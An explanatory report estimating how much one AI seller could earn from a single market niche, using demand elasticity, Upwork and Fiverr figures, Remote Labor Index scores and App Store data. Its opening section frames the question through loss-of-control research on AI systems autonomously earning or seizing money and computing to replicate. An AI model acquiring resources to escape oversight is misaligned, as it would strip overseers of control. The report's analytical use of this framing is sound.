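# How much an AI could earn from any single niche: market depth and demand ceilings

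## What limits the income from one niche

Any market limits what one seller can earn, because buyers and their budgets are finite. Most sellers never get near that limit. A translator, for example, runs out of hours long before running out of documents to translate. AI removes this shortage of hours, because once a system can do one paid job well, its operator can start a thousand copies of it. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, working in parallel with others that share its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). A thousand copies can do a thousand times the work, but they don't earn a thousand times as much, because the number of buyers and their budgets are still limited.

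Companies that sell work done by AI have a commercial interest in how much an AI could earn from one niche. AI safety researchers are interested because of the risk of loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A system in that position would need computing power, which costs money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the capabilities that bear on the risk. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers four abilities that an AI agent would need to replicate on its own, including getting the money or computing to run new copies. Experts disagree about whether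 loss-of-control scenarios are plausible at all. How much such a system could earn from a market is a narrower question, mostly of economics.

A niche here means one kind of product or service sold to one set of buyers through one main channel, such as logo design for small firms on a single freelance marketplace. Its ceiling is the most that one seller could earn from it in a year, no matter how much the seller produced. *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (Cournot, 1838), an early mathematical treatment of monopoly, also uses the year as its unit, because human wants recur within that span. Income can be gross, meaning what buyers pay, or net, meaning what remains after platform fees, computing and other costs. A niche with a large gross ceiling may have a net ceiling close to zero.

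An expanding seller usually meets falling prices first, because the buyers who would pay most already have what they want and the next ones will pay less. A platform cap, which is a marketplace rule limiting how much one account or person may list, sell or be paid for, can limit income sooner, however eager the buyers are. Even without a cap, demand is finite. Cournot assumed that people would consume only a finite amount of any article even if it were free. AI can also shrink demand through self-supply, when buyers use AI to make what they used to buy. Some niches pay sellers from a shared pool, a fixed sum divided in proportion to use, so one seller's gain is the others' loss and extra output doesn't increase the total.

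### Where income peaks

Falling prices are one limit on the income from a niche. If everyone pays the same price, a seller who lowers it to win one more buyer also collects less from all the buyers who would have paid the old price. Marginal revenue is the change in total income from selling one more unit, after accounting for that price cut. LibreTexts' *Marginal Revenue and the Elasticity of Demand* compares the income gained, which is the extra units times the new price, with the income lost, which is the price cut times the old quantity. Selling more raises total income only while the gain is larger than the loss.

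Let p be the price and q the number of units sold in a year, so that total income is pq. Differentiating with respect to q gives

MR = p + q(dp/dq)

where dp/dq is negative, because more units sell only at a lower price. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. In symbols, e = −(dq/dp)(p/q). It follows that q(dp/dq) = −p/e, and the expression for marginal revenue becomes

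MR = p(1 − 1/e)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Monopoly I* (2023) has a plus sign in the same formula only because it uses the other common convention of writing elasticity as a negative number.

One more sale adds half its price to the seller's income when e is 2, but subtracts its full price when e is 0.5. When e is 1, a one percent price cut brings in one percent more sales, so the two effects cancel and marginal revenue is zero. As sales grow, income therefore rises while e is above 1, peaks when e equals 1, and falls once e drops below 1.

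In this example, buyers in a niche will order q jobs a year at a price of p = 100 − 0.01q dollars, so every hundred extra jobs lower the price of all of them by a dollar. The figures below are for a single seller who does all the jobs, and income is gross.

| Jobs a year | Price per job | Elasticity | Marginal revenue | Gross income a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $90 | 9 | $80 | $90,000 |
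| 2,500 | $75 | 3 | $50 | $187,500 |
| 5,000 | $50 | 1 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 7,500 | $25 | 0.33 | −$50 | $187,500 |
| 9,000 | $10 | 0.11 | −$80 | $90,000 |
| 10,000 | $0 | 0 | −$100 | $0 |

Income peaks at $250,000 a year, from 5,000 jobs at $50 each. Every further job lowers it. The first lowers it by only a cent, but at 6,000 jobs the seller earns $10,000 a year less than at the peak.

If one copy of an AI system completes 100 such jobs a year, a single copy earns $9,900. Fifty copies earn $250,000, about 25 times as much for 50 times the work. A hundred copies could do every job buyers want even at a price of zero, so the other nine hundred of the thousand would have no work. Much the same happens if the seller brings out new products instead of more of the old one, because the new products draw sales away from its existing ones, an effect called cannibalization.

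When each job costs something to do, the most profitable output is slightly below the one that maximizes revenue. Cournot's first example was the owner of a mineral spring, who has no costs and lowers the price until gross receipts stop rising. His second was a maker of artificial mineral water, who must pay for materials and labour. This producer cares about net receipts, and stops when one more litre would add more to costs than to receipts. If each job in the example costs $10 in computing, the seller does best at 4,500 jobs and a price of $55, for $247,500 gross and $202,500 net. Gross receipts peak at 5,000 jobs, but the net there is only $200,000. Bergman (2020) points out in *The Monopoly Model* that the output that maximizes revenue also maximizes profit only when an extra unit costs nothing to make.

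A platform cap can hold a seller's income below what demand would allow. If the marketplace allows one account 2,000 jobs a year, and nobody else serves the niche, the price settles at $80 and the seller earns $160,000 gross. Marginal revenue is then still $60, so the seller would do more jobs if the rule allowed it. Bergman describes a real example, a study of the National Hockey League by Donald Ferguson and three other economists. They estimated demand for each team's tickets over three seasons and assumed that one more spectator costs a team nothing. Marginal revenue was about zero for teams that did not usually sell out, but positive for teams that did, because their stadiums were full before revenue reached its peak. So at least some sellers who face a whole demand curve seem to find the point where revenue peaks and sell no more than that.

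All this assumes that every buyer pays the same price. A seller who could charge each buyer the most they would pay could win new customers without cutting the price for existing ones. In the example, that seller would collect $500,000 a year, which is twice the single-price peak and the most this niche could yield. No seller knows every buyer's limit, but freelancers quote job by job and software firms sell cheap and expensive versions of the same product, so a ceiling calculated from a single price may be somewhat low.

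### Why a small seller does not notice

Few freelancers worry about their marginal revenue, and rightly, because when their extra work lowers the price, other sellers bear almost all of the loss. Suppose many sellers together do 4,000 jobs a year in a niche, at $60 each. A newcomer adds ten jobs, which lowers the price by ten cents, and earns $599. The other sellers lose ten cents on each of their 4,000 jobs, or $400 in total, but each loses too little to notice. If one seller had been doing all 4,000 jobs, the same ten extra jobs would have added only $199 to its income, because it would also have borne the $400 loss.

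If a seller makes a share s of all the sales in a niche and its rivals do not change their output, its marginal revenue is p(1 − s/e), where p is the price and e is the price elasticity of demand. For a seller with a thousandth of the market, at e = 1, that is 99.9 percent of the price. Economists call such a seller a price taker because its output has almost no effect on the price, so its income grows nearly in proportion to its output. As s approaches 1, the formula approaches the one for a single seller, and at e = 1 further output no longer adds income.

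Small sellers can therefore push a market past the point where total income peaks. At 6,000 jobs and $40 per job, ten more jobs bring a newcomer $399 but reduce the other sellers' combined income by $600. The newcomer has reason to take the jobs even though total income in the niche falls by $201. Copies of one AI system that undercut each other would reduce their own operator's income in the same way.

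Early earnings are therefore also a poor guide to later ones. If someone puts a single copy on a marketplace and multiplies its monthly earnings by a thousand, the estimate will be too high, because one copy is a price taker, too small to affect the price, while a thousand copies would be most of the market. The error grows with scale, at a rate that depends on market depth, which is how much can be sold or traded before the price moves noticeably against the seller or trader. The market in the example is shallow, since a hundred jobs move the price by a dollar. Large financial markets are far deeper, but big traders there face the same problem. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader with private information who behaves as a monopolist, considering how each trade affects the current price and later trading opportunities.

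### When lower prices enlarge the market

The straight demand line in the example guarantees that total spending peaks at some price, because elasticity falls steadily as the price drops. Here the peak comes at half the highest price anyone would pay. Real demand may have a different shape. Suppose an observer knows only that buyers currently order 5,000 jobs a year at $50. That fits the straight line, but it also fits a curve along which elasticity is 2 at every price. Halving the price gives 7,500 jobs and $187,500 in total spending on the line, and 20,000 jobs and $500,000 on the curve. At $5 a job, total spending is $47,500 on the line and $2.5 million on the curve. Current spending of $250,000 is therefore the ceiling if demand follows the line, but only a tenth of what buyers would spend at $5 if it follows the curve.

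Lower production costs raise income much more in the elastic case. Under the markup rule in the MIT notes, a seller facing an elasticity of 2 earns the most by charging twice the cost of one more unit. If computing costs $10 a job, the best price is $20 and net income is $312,500 a year. If computing costs fall to $1 a job, the best price is $2 and net income rises to about $3.1 million. With straight-line demand, the same fall in cost raises net income from $202,500 to about $245,000.

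There is good historical evidence that demand can stay elastic for a long time. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first increased employment in these industries because demand was highly elastic. When prices fell, buyers bought so much more that the industries needed more workers, even though each worker produced more. An estimate of the textile market based on early prices would have been far too low. Bengio and colleagues apply the same condition to AI's effect on jobs: employment can grow if demand grows at least as fast as productivity, and may shrink if it does not.

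Bessen also found that the expansion ended when demand in these industries eventually became satiated, and further automation then eliminated jobs. Cournot's remark about free goods shows why demand has a limit. If elasticity stayed at 2 at every price, sales would grow without limit as the price approached zero, and no product has that many buyers. An elastic niche therefore still has a ceiling, though a higher one. Bessen's data also describe employment in whole industries. A single seller benefits from growth in total spending only if rivals with equally low costs do not capture that spending first or push the price down towards cost.

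Whether a price cut raises or lowers total revenue therefore depends on which side of the revenue peak the current price is on. Cournot wanted official statistics to sort important goods into two classes on this basis, and he noted that this requires only two observations, not the whole demand curve. In his invented example, France consumes 100 million kilograms of sugar at 2 francs a kilogram and 99 million at 2 francs 10 centimes. A five percent rise in price reduces sales by one percent, so elasticity is about 0.2. Total spending rises from 200 million francs to 207.9 million, which means that cheaper sugar would bring its sellers less money. Anyone who can observe sales before and after a price change can run the same test on a freelance service or an app, and the falling price of access to AI models provides similar data for AI services. But the test holds only near the prices tried.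 A seller who can cut prices by 90 percent is going far beyond the range where anyone has observed buyers, so both the straight demand line and the demand curve are guesses there.

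## Freelance work on Upwork and Fiverr

Upwork and Fiverr are online marketplaces where businesses hire freelancers for work such as design, programming and translation. On Upwork, a client usually posts a job and freelancers bid for it, while on Fiverr, sellers list services for buyers to order. Both companies publish quarterly results, so their buyers' total spending is public.

At the end of the third quarter of 2026, Upwork had 717,000 active clients. They spent an average of $5,418 each over a year, a record according to finanzen.at's *Upwork* (2026), or about $3.9 billion in all. Upwork calls this total gross services volume, and the company's fees come out of it. In the previous quarter's results, Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 clients at $5,230 each, or just under $4.0 billion.

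Fiverr is much smaller. Fiverr (2026) counted 2.7 million active buyers in the year to June 2026, who spent an average of $368 each, for a gross total of about $1.0 billion. Spending has since dropped. Fiverr's marketplace revenue, the money it keeps from freelance orders, was $55.4 million in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *Fiverr Q3 Earnings Drop, Raises FY26 Outlook; Shares Climb* (2026). If Fiverr still kept 28 percent of what buyers paid, as it did in the year to June, buyers spent about $200 million that quarter, or $0.8 billion at an annual rate.

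Buyers on the two sites therefore spend a little under $5 billion a year in total, which is the most a seller could gross at today's prices by doing every job on both. Each site contains many niches. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* counts 64 domains of work on Upwork. If Upwork's clients spread their spending evenly across them, each domain would be worth about $61 million a year gross. The domains must differ a lot in size, but few can be worth more than a few hundred million dollars a year.

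### Small jobs are disappearing

In November 2025, after a quarter of 2 percent volume growth, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said the company was on a path to "sustained, multi-year growth". Volume was flat by the first quarter of 2026 and then began to fall.

| Quarter | Upwork's gross services volume, change on a year earlier | Upwork's active clients | Fiverr's marketplace revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
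| Q3 2025 | +2% | 794,000 | $73.6 million |
| Q2 2026 | −3.6% | 763,000 | $63.1 million |
| Q3 2026 | −10.1% | 717,000 | $55.4 million |

Upwork lost about 10 percent of its active clients in the year to September 2026, and Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell by 24.7 percent. In October, Fiverr raised its full-year forecast, but its chief financial officer, Esti Levy-Dadon, credited the company's services segment, which includes advertising and seller subscriptions.

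Spending per client has meanwhile risen on both sites, which may partly be because the clients who left spent less than average. Suppose nine clients spend $1,000 a year each and a tenth spends $41,000, for an average of $5,000. If five of the small clients leave, the average rises to $9,000, although nobody is spending more and the total has fallen by 10 percent. Fiverr's figures fit this pattern. In the year to June 2026, it lost 21.9 percent of its buyers while spending per buyer rose by 15.6 percent, which implies that total spending fell by about 10 percent.

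The losses are mostly in small jobs. MarketBeat, in a machine-written summary of Fiverr's second-quarter earnings call, reports that the number of transactions fell by at least 10 percent over a year in most categories of project below $1,000. Writing and translation fell most, by more than 24 percent. The number of clients completing projects above $1,000 grew by 13 percent, and projects of that size grew by 34 percent in programming and 25 percent in graphics and design. But projects above $1,000 made up only 15 percent of the value of completed projects, or about $150 million of the $1.0 billion a year.

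AI-related work is growing too, though more slowly than before. Upwork (2025) reported that spending on it rose by 53 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Growth had slowed to 22 percent by the second quarter of 2026, although AI strategy and consulting still grew by more than 50 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study made with Upwork, finds larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills in AI-related projects. Clients are therefore still willing to pay freelancers to set up and manage AI. That growth is only partly relevant to someone selling an AI's output, since some of these clients are paying for a person's advice on how to use AI.

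### Self-supply and lost search traffic

Both companies give two main reasons for the decline. The first is that buyers now use AI for some work, mainly simple tasks, instead of hiring freelancers. Brown said in August 2026 that lower-complexity work "continues to shift toward automation", and Levy-Dadon attributed Fiverr's loss of buyers mainly to the shrinking of low-value orders. The second is search. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said that Google's AI-generated answers reduce clicks on both paid and ordinary links, so fewer people reach the site. Changes to Google search have also reduced Upwork's referrals, especially from searches that do not include a brand name, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The labour market is a third factor for Upwork, which assumed no improvement in it when it cut its 2026 revenue forecast in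 August.

Neither company has said how much of the fall comes from each cause, and the split affects the ceiling. When a client stops buying logos because an AI model makes them, every seller loses that demand. A client who searched for a logo designer and never saw Fiverr may still have hired one through another channel, where a seller could follow the demand.

Fiverr's category figures offer a weak test of how much of the decline came from self-supply rather than lost search traffic. Lost search traffic should hurt most categories to a similar degree, while self-supply should hurt most where AI models are strongest. Most categories fell by at least 10 percent, but writing and translation, which are among the things language models do best, fell by more than 20 percent. That suggests self-supply accounts for a good part of the decline, at least in text work. It isn't proof, because translation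 buyers may depend on search more than other buyers do. A causal estimate would need to compare similar freelancers or job types that differed only in their exposure to AI.

The effect on freelancers' pay is even harder to infer from these figures. Spending per client can rise while the typical freelancer earns less, if more freelancers compete for the work or a few specialists take the large projects. Similarly, AI may not have caused the larger budgets that OpenAI found in AI-related projects, since clients with big projects may simply be the ones who ask for AI.

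### What AI agents can do

The best direct evidence on how much of this work AI could take over comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test for comparing AI systems from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The two organizations collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These projects were worth $143,991 in total, with a mean of $600 and a median of $200. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

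An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own, receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. They score it 1 if it fails the brief, 2 if it meets the freelancer's standard and 3 if it exceeds that standard. In the original method, three judges scored each project and the majority decided; agreement between judges was 94.4 percent. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3.

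When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a success rate of 2.5 percent. Almost half of the failed projects were of poor quality, some of them childlike, and more than a third were incomplete, with truncated videos or missing files. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. Some reports give 16.1 percent for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had at first evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

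The sixfold increase is a poor measure of how much the models improved, because the test setup also changed. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, and a second agent criticized its drafts the way a demanding client would. A commercial seller could do the same, so the later setup is probably the better guide to what AI can earn.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the regular work of their employer, the research organization Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Both models averaged 65 percent on a rubric, so the score can't be compared with a percentage of whole projects accepted. Still, 15.8 percent is probably too low for the best models of autumn 2026.

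In February 2026, before the latest scores came out, Epoch AI published a detailed review of the index, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards multimedia work because the judges have to be able to look at or listen to the result. The agent also gets everything it needs at the start of each project and delivers once, whereas real clients change their minds and ask for revisions. Brand and Burnham thought the early tests underrated the models, which had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. They also found too little information on how the judges were led to think like a paying client and how many judges scored the later models. In their view, a high score would mean that AI had sped up parts of freelance jobs without replacing the whole job.

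These criticisms imply different biases. Better software has already raised scores, and the emphasis on multimedia probably makes AI look worse than it would on text, but the use of single exchanges makes it look better. The test is also stricter than the market. According to a footnote, all the freelancers whose work served as the standard had at least 2,000 hours and $23,000 in earnings on Upwork, so the agents had to match experienced professionals, while some clients would have accepted weaker work.

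### A ceiling at today's prices

If AI could do 15.8 percent of the work on Upwork, measured by value, and one seller won all of it, that seller would gross about $614 million a year at today's prices. Upwork's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 20 percent of its gross services volume. If that percentage is the cost of using the platform, the seller would have $491 million left. The same calculation for Fiverr gives $157 million gross and $113 million after Fiverr's 28 percent share, but these figures are less reliable because the test projects all came from Upwork.

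Suppose an AI seller spends $150 on computing for each job, the most that Fable 5 could spend on a project, and charges $600, the average in the index. At that price, $614 million pays for about a million jobs, which cost the seller $153 million in computing. The table shows what happens to this seller on Upwork if prices fall and the number of jobs stays the same.

| Price per job | Gross income a year | After platform fees | After fees and computing |
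|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (today) | $614 million | $491 million | $338 million |
| $300 (50% lower) | $307 million | $246 million | $92 million |
| $120 (80% lower) | $123 million | $98 million | −$55 million |

Halving the price cuts net income by almost three quarters. At $120 a job, the price no longer covers the cost of computing. The loss in the last row is pessimistic, because $150 is a spending limit and many projects will have cost less. If computing cost $50 a job, the budget that the Center for AI Safety gave the other new models, the seller would still net about $47 million.

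Falls of this size are plausible because rivals and clients can rent the same model as the seller. A client has little reason to pay $600 for something that costs $150 to produce. Some clients will pay extra to avoid writing instructions and checking the result. It is unclear how much extra, but they won't pay more than it would cost them to do the work themselves, and that cost falls whenever computing gets cheaper.

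Lower prices could also bring in clients who can't afford freelancers today. If the price elasticity of demand were 2 at every price, halving the price would quadruple the number of jobs and double gross income to $1.2 billion. Computing costs would also quadruple, so net income would be $368 million, only slightly more than at today's price. The recent figures from Upwork and Fiverr don't establish whether demand is that elastic. They record a fall in spending when the alternative to hiring a freelancer got cheaper, not clients' response to freelancers cutting their own prices. An AI seller that charged less than freelancers and less than it costs clients to do the work themselves might find many new customers, but nobody has observed this yet.

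All these figures also assume that the seller knows in advance which jobs its AI can do. A seller that attempted every job on Upwork would run about 6.5 million projects a year, assuming each job pays $600. At $150 per project, computing could cost up to $971 million, more than the $614 million the seller would collect from the jobs its AI got right. The failed attempts would also leave many clients with bad work.

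Choosing the right jobs, or at least catching failures before delivery, is therefore valuable, but AI is still poor at it. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges accepted 8.3 percent. So at least 55 percent of the projects that the automated judge approved would have failed with human judges, and for GPT-5.5 the figure was at least 65 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have come from was malformed. A checker has to open the 3D file to notice. A seller could pay people to do that, but it would then again be limited by how many hours people can work.

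### Why a benchmark share is not a market share

The step from 15.8 percent of test projects to 15.8 percent of Upwork's revenue is the weakest in the calculation. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 domains. It leaves out work that needs direct contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a site's position in search results. AI might do better or worse in the missing domains, and it might do well in customer service, but the index provides no evidence about them.

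The 15.8 percent rate also comes from a small sample, 38 accepted projects out of 240. Even if these were a random sample of Upwork's work, which they are not, the usual margin of error would put the rate between about 11 and 20 percent, or roughly $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion gross. The rate also counts every project equally, while income depends on price. The median price is $200 and the mean is three times that, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. An agent that succeeded only on cheap projects would earn well under 15.8 percent of it. This seems less likely because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer, and Brand and Burnham note that longer projects tend to pay more in this data.

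An AI may also lose jobs it could do, because clients choose from a profile, reviews and a proposal before any work exists. A human freelancer who is no better than the AI may win because the client has hired them before or wants someone to answer for mistakes. Rivals using the same model would take a share of the remaining jobs. With ten equally good AI sellers, each would gross about $61 million on average, even if competition didn't lower prices.

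Self-supply makes the problem worse, since the jobs AI can do well enough to sell are also the ones clients can most easily stop buying. So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than the market has shrunk. In autumn 2025, 2.5 percent of Upwork's $4.0 billion was $100 million. A year later the same calculation gives $614 million, while Upwork's annual volume has fallen by only a little over $100 million. If that continued, the gross ceiling would keep rising for some time. But volume may start to fall faster, because clients probably take a while to learn what AI can do for them, and the yearly decline in Upwork's volume nearly tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

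### Accounts, identity checks and paid bids

Platform rules limit a single seller well before it could earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Upwork and Fiverr allow one account per person and check users' identities, so an operator who runs a thousand copies of a model still has one profile and one set of reviews. In 2026 Upwork opened a connection through which freelancers can direct AI agents to look for jobs and help manage their work. This lets one person do much more through their one account.

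Upwork also charges freelancers to bid on jobs, using tokens called Connects. If a bid costs c dollars and wins with probability w, winning a job costs c/w on average. For example, if a bid costs $2 and one in twenty succeeds, each job costs $40 to win, which is about 7% of a $600 project but 20% of a $200 one. A seller that wants more work has to bid on jobs that suit it less well, so w falls and each additional job costs more to win. Having several copies of an AI bid on the same job doesn't help, because the client will usually hire only one.

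Bidding was getting more expensive even while the market was still growing. In the third quarter of 2025, Upwork's income from Connects rose by 18 percent on a year earlier and the value of work on the site by 2 percent, so freelancers were paying about 16 percent more in bids for each dollar of work. AI may be part of the cause, since it makes proposals quick to write and Upwork offers a tool that writes them. Upwork has also kept slightly more of each dollar that clients spend, as its revenue fell by about 8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while volume fell by 10.1 percent.

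## Apps in the App Store and Google Play

Unlike a freelance job, an app can be made once and sold any number of times. The two main outlets are Apple's App Store for iPhones and Google Play for Android phones. AI has made apps much cheaper to produce, even for people who can't program, because they can describe what they want and have an AI model write the code, which is called vibe coding. The number of new apps has jumped since early 2025, creating something like a natural experiment. If a shortage of apps had been limiting downloads, downloads should have jumped too.

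### Twice as many new apps, 2 percent more downloads

Most of the figures in the news come from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, published in The Information, reported that 235,800 new apps reached the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* quotes a later New York Times article that put the total for the first half of the year at about 560,000, which leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter. Laurence's *Quelles apps font exploser l'App Store en 2026* adds Sensor Tower's estimates of downloads.

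| Period | New App Store apps | Change on a year earlier | App Store downloads | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 600,000 | +30% | 35.4 billion | +3% |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | +100% | 17.6 billion | +2% |

Downloads were already growing slowly before the number of new apps doubled, so the new apps may not have caused any of the 2 percent increase. The first half of 2026 had about 280,000 more new apps and about 350 million more downloads than the first half of 2025. Even if every extra download had gone to the extra apps, they would have averaged only about 1,200 downloads each.

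MacStories warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from its own incomplete data. This is a bigger problem for download estimates than for app counts, since anyone can see what is in the store. A second tracker, Appfigures, found similar growth in supply. According to Digital Today, the number of App Store launches counted by Appfigures rose by 80 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 89 percent in April.

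The trackers agree less about 2025, putting growth at either 24 or 30 percent. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives the lower figure and a 2025 total of 557,000. Appfigures published it on 5 December, and at the same daily rate the full year would have reached about 600,000, which is Sensor Tower's total. The early date can explain at most part of the difference, because the investment firm a16z also found 24 percent growth, for all twelve months and apparently from Sensor Tower's data, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*. One reason may be that apps leave the store, since a count of the apps still listed misses more old apps than new ones and makes growth look faster than it was.

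### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the best study of what happens between writing code and finding users. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated how much more each produced after starting to use an AI coding tool.

Many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately, so comparing them with adopters would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed the same trend. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the initial burst of experimenting. The study separates autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, from agents that the developer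 supervises and agents that complete a task on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a pull request asks others to review changes before they become part of a project.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
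| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

A developer with all three tools thus makes almost three times as many commits but releases only 30 percent more software. The 30 percent excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Releases rose 29 percent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own supervised agent.

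Since nobody assigned the tools at random, developers may have adopted them just when they were about to be busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23 percent. Even if that 23 percent came entirely from people adopting tools at busy times, most of the AI effect on commits would remain, though the smaller effect on releases is less certain.

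Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by one percent. The exponent ρ depends on how easily that input can replace human effort, and is negative when replacement is difficult. The values θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3 best fit the results for autocomplete. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 percent, and releases, four stages later, by about 9 percent. The model is highly simplified, as its makers acknowledge, but it shows how a tool can remove almost all the effort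 from one task without increasing releases much.

### Few of the new apps find users

The study also covers four marketplaces. New apps on the App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000 a month. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, but there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

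Demirer and colleagues added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on the App Store and installations on Google Play and Chrome. The total was roughly flat on the App Store and Google Play and kept falling on Chrome. Their summary mentions all four marketplaces, but the usage data cover only these three, and only new apps. The evidence that demand for apps as a whole is barely rising comes from Sensor Tower's download data.

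The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not help users by suiting their tastes better, since such apps would have found a small audience. That seems too strong, because the number of new apps that found a small audience may still have grown. Applied to Sensor Tower's counts, these rates imply that about 27,000 of the new apps from the first quarter of 2025 reached ten ratings, and about 33,000 a year later. On this rough estimate, one in eighteen of the additional apps reached ten ratings, compared with one in five of the new apps from the first quarter of 2025.

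The flat usage has two possible explanations. One is that human work still limits production. AI writes the code, but people have to test the app, polish it and adapt it to what users want, and many new apps are poor because nobody did this. The other is that people have limited time for apps and limited ways of discovering them, so new apps mostly compete for the same attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell the two apart with their data.

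Unfinished products and limited user attention could both hold apps back, but only limited attention is a demand ceiling. AI could fix unfinished apps once it learns to test and improve them, and a seller running many capable AI copies might do so before anyone else. If attention is the limit, better production lets that seller take users from rivals but adds little to total demand.

There is some evidence for both explanations. TechSpot attributes the current surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, and describes users' complaints about bad copies of established apps. The surge also came later in software that programmers make for one another. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, found no obvious AI effect on the number of new Python packages until March 2026, when that number nearly doubled from a year earlier. Much of the first wave of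 apps may therefore have been bad. On the other hand, most apps are free to download and mainly take up users' time, so a newcomer can't enlarge the market by cutting the price, as a freelancer might. A store could test the two explanations by recommending some new apps at random. If those apps kept their users as well as established apps do, the main obstacle would be getting noticed.

### What a thousand apps would earn

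Users spent $85.6 billion on apps other than games in 2025 and $81.8 billion on games, according to the Sensor Tower figures in Dubach. The total of $167 billion covers both stores before they take their commission, and it excludes advertising. Apple publishes a far larger figure for sales that the App Store facilitates, but most of those sales are of physical goods and services, such as retail and travel (Apple, 2026).

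Spending has grown faster than downloads. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *App Store-Umsätze* that in the second quarter of 2026, users spent $24.4 billion on apps other than games, up 14.6 percent, and $19.2 billion on games, down 4.5 percent, for a combined rise of about 5 percent. Generative AI apps contributed most to the growth, so people spend more when a new kind of product is useful enough. More apps of an existing kind, such as to-do lists, would probably not have the same effect.

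It is harder to tell how much of this money goes to the largest publishers, because the totals combine OpenAI's revenue with that of hobbyists. But if 86 percent of new apps have fewer than ten ratings after three months, the other 14 percent probably earn almost all the money that new apps make.

The median new app may well earn nothing, though no reliable public figure exists. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) examined 178,637 apps that had appeared in the App Store's charts since early October. Only 26.7 percent of the free ones sold subscriptions or anything else inside the app. The rest must earn from advertising or outside the store, if they earn at all. Apps that reach a chart are also already more successful than most.

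The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes two apps by Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago. He spent several weeks using AI to make a news app called InfoDrizzle, which had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. His second app, which turns photos into digital stamps, had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000, according to Laurence. The second app made about 15 cents per download, compared with an average of 96 cents gross for apps other than games in the second quarter of 2026.

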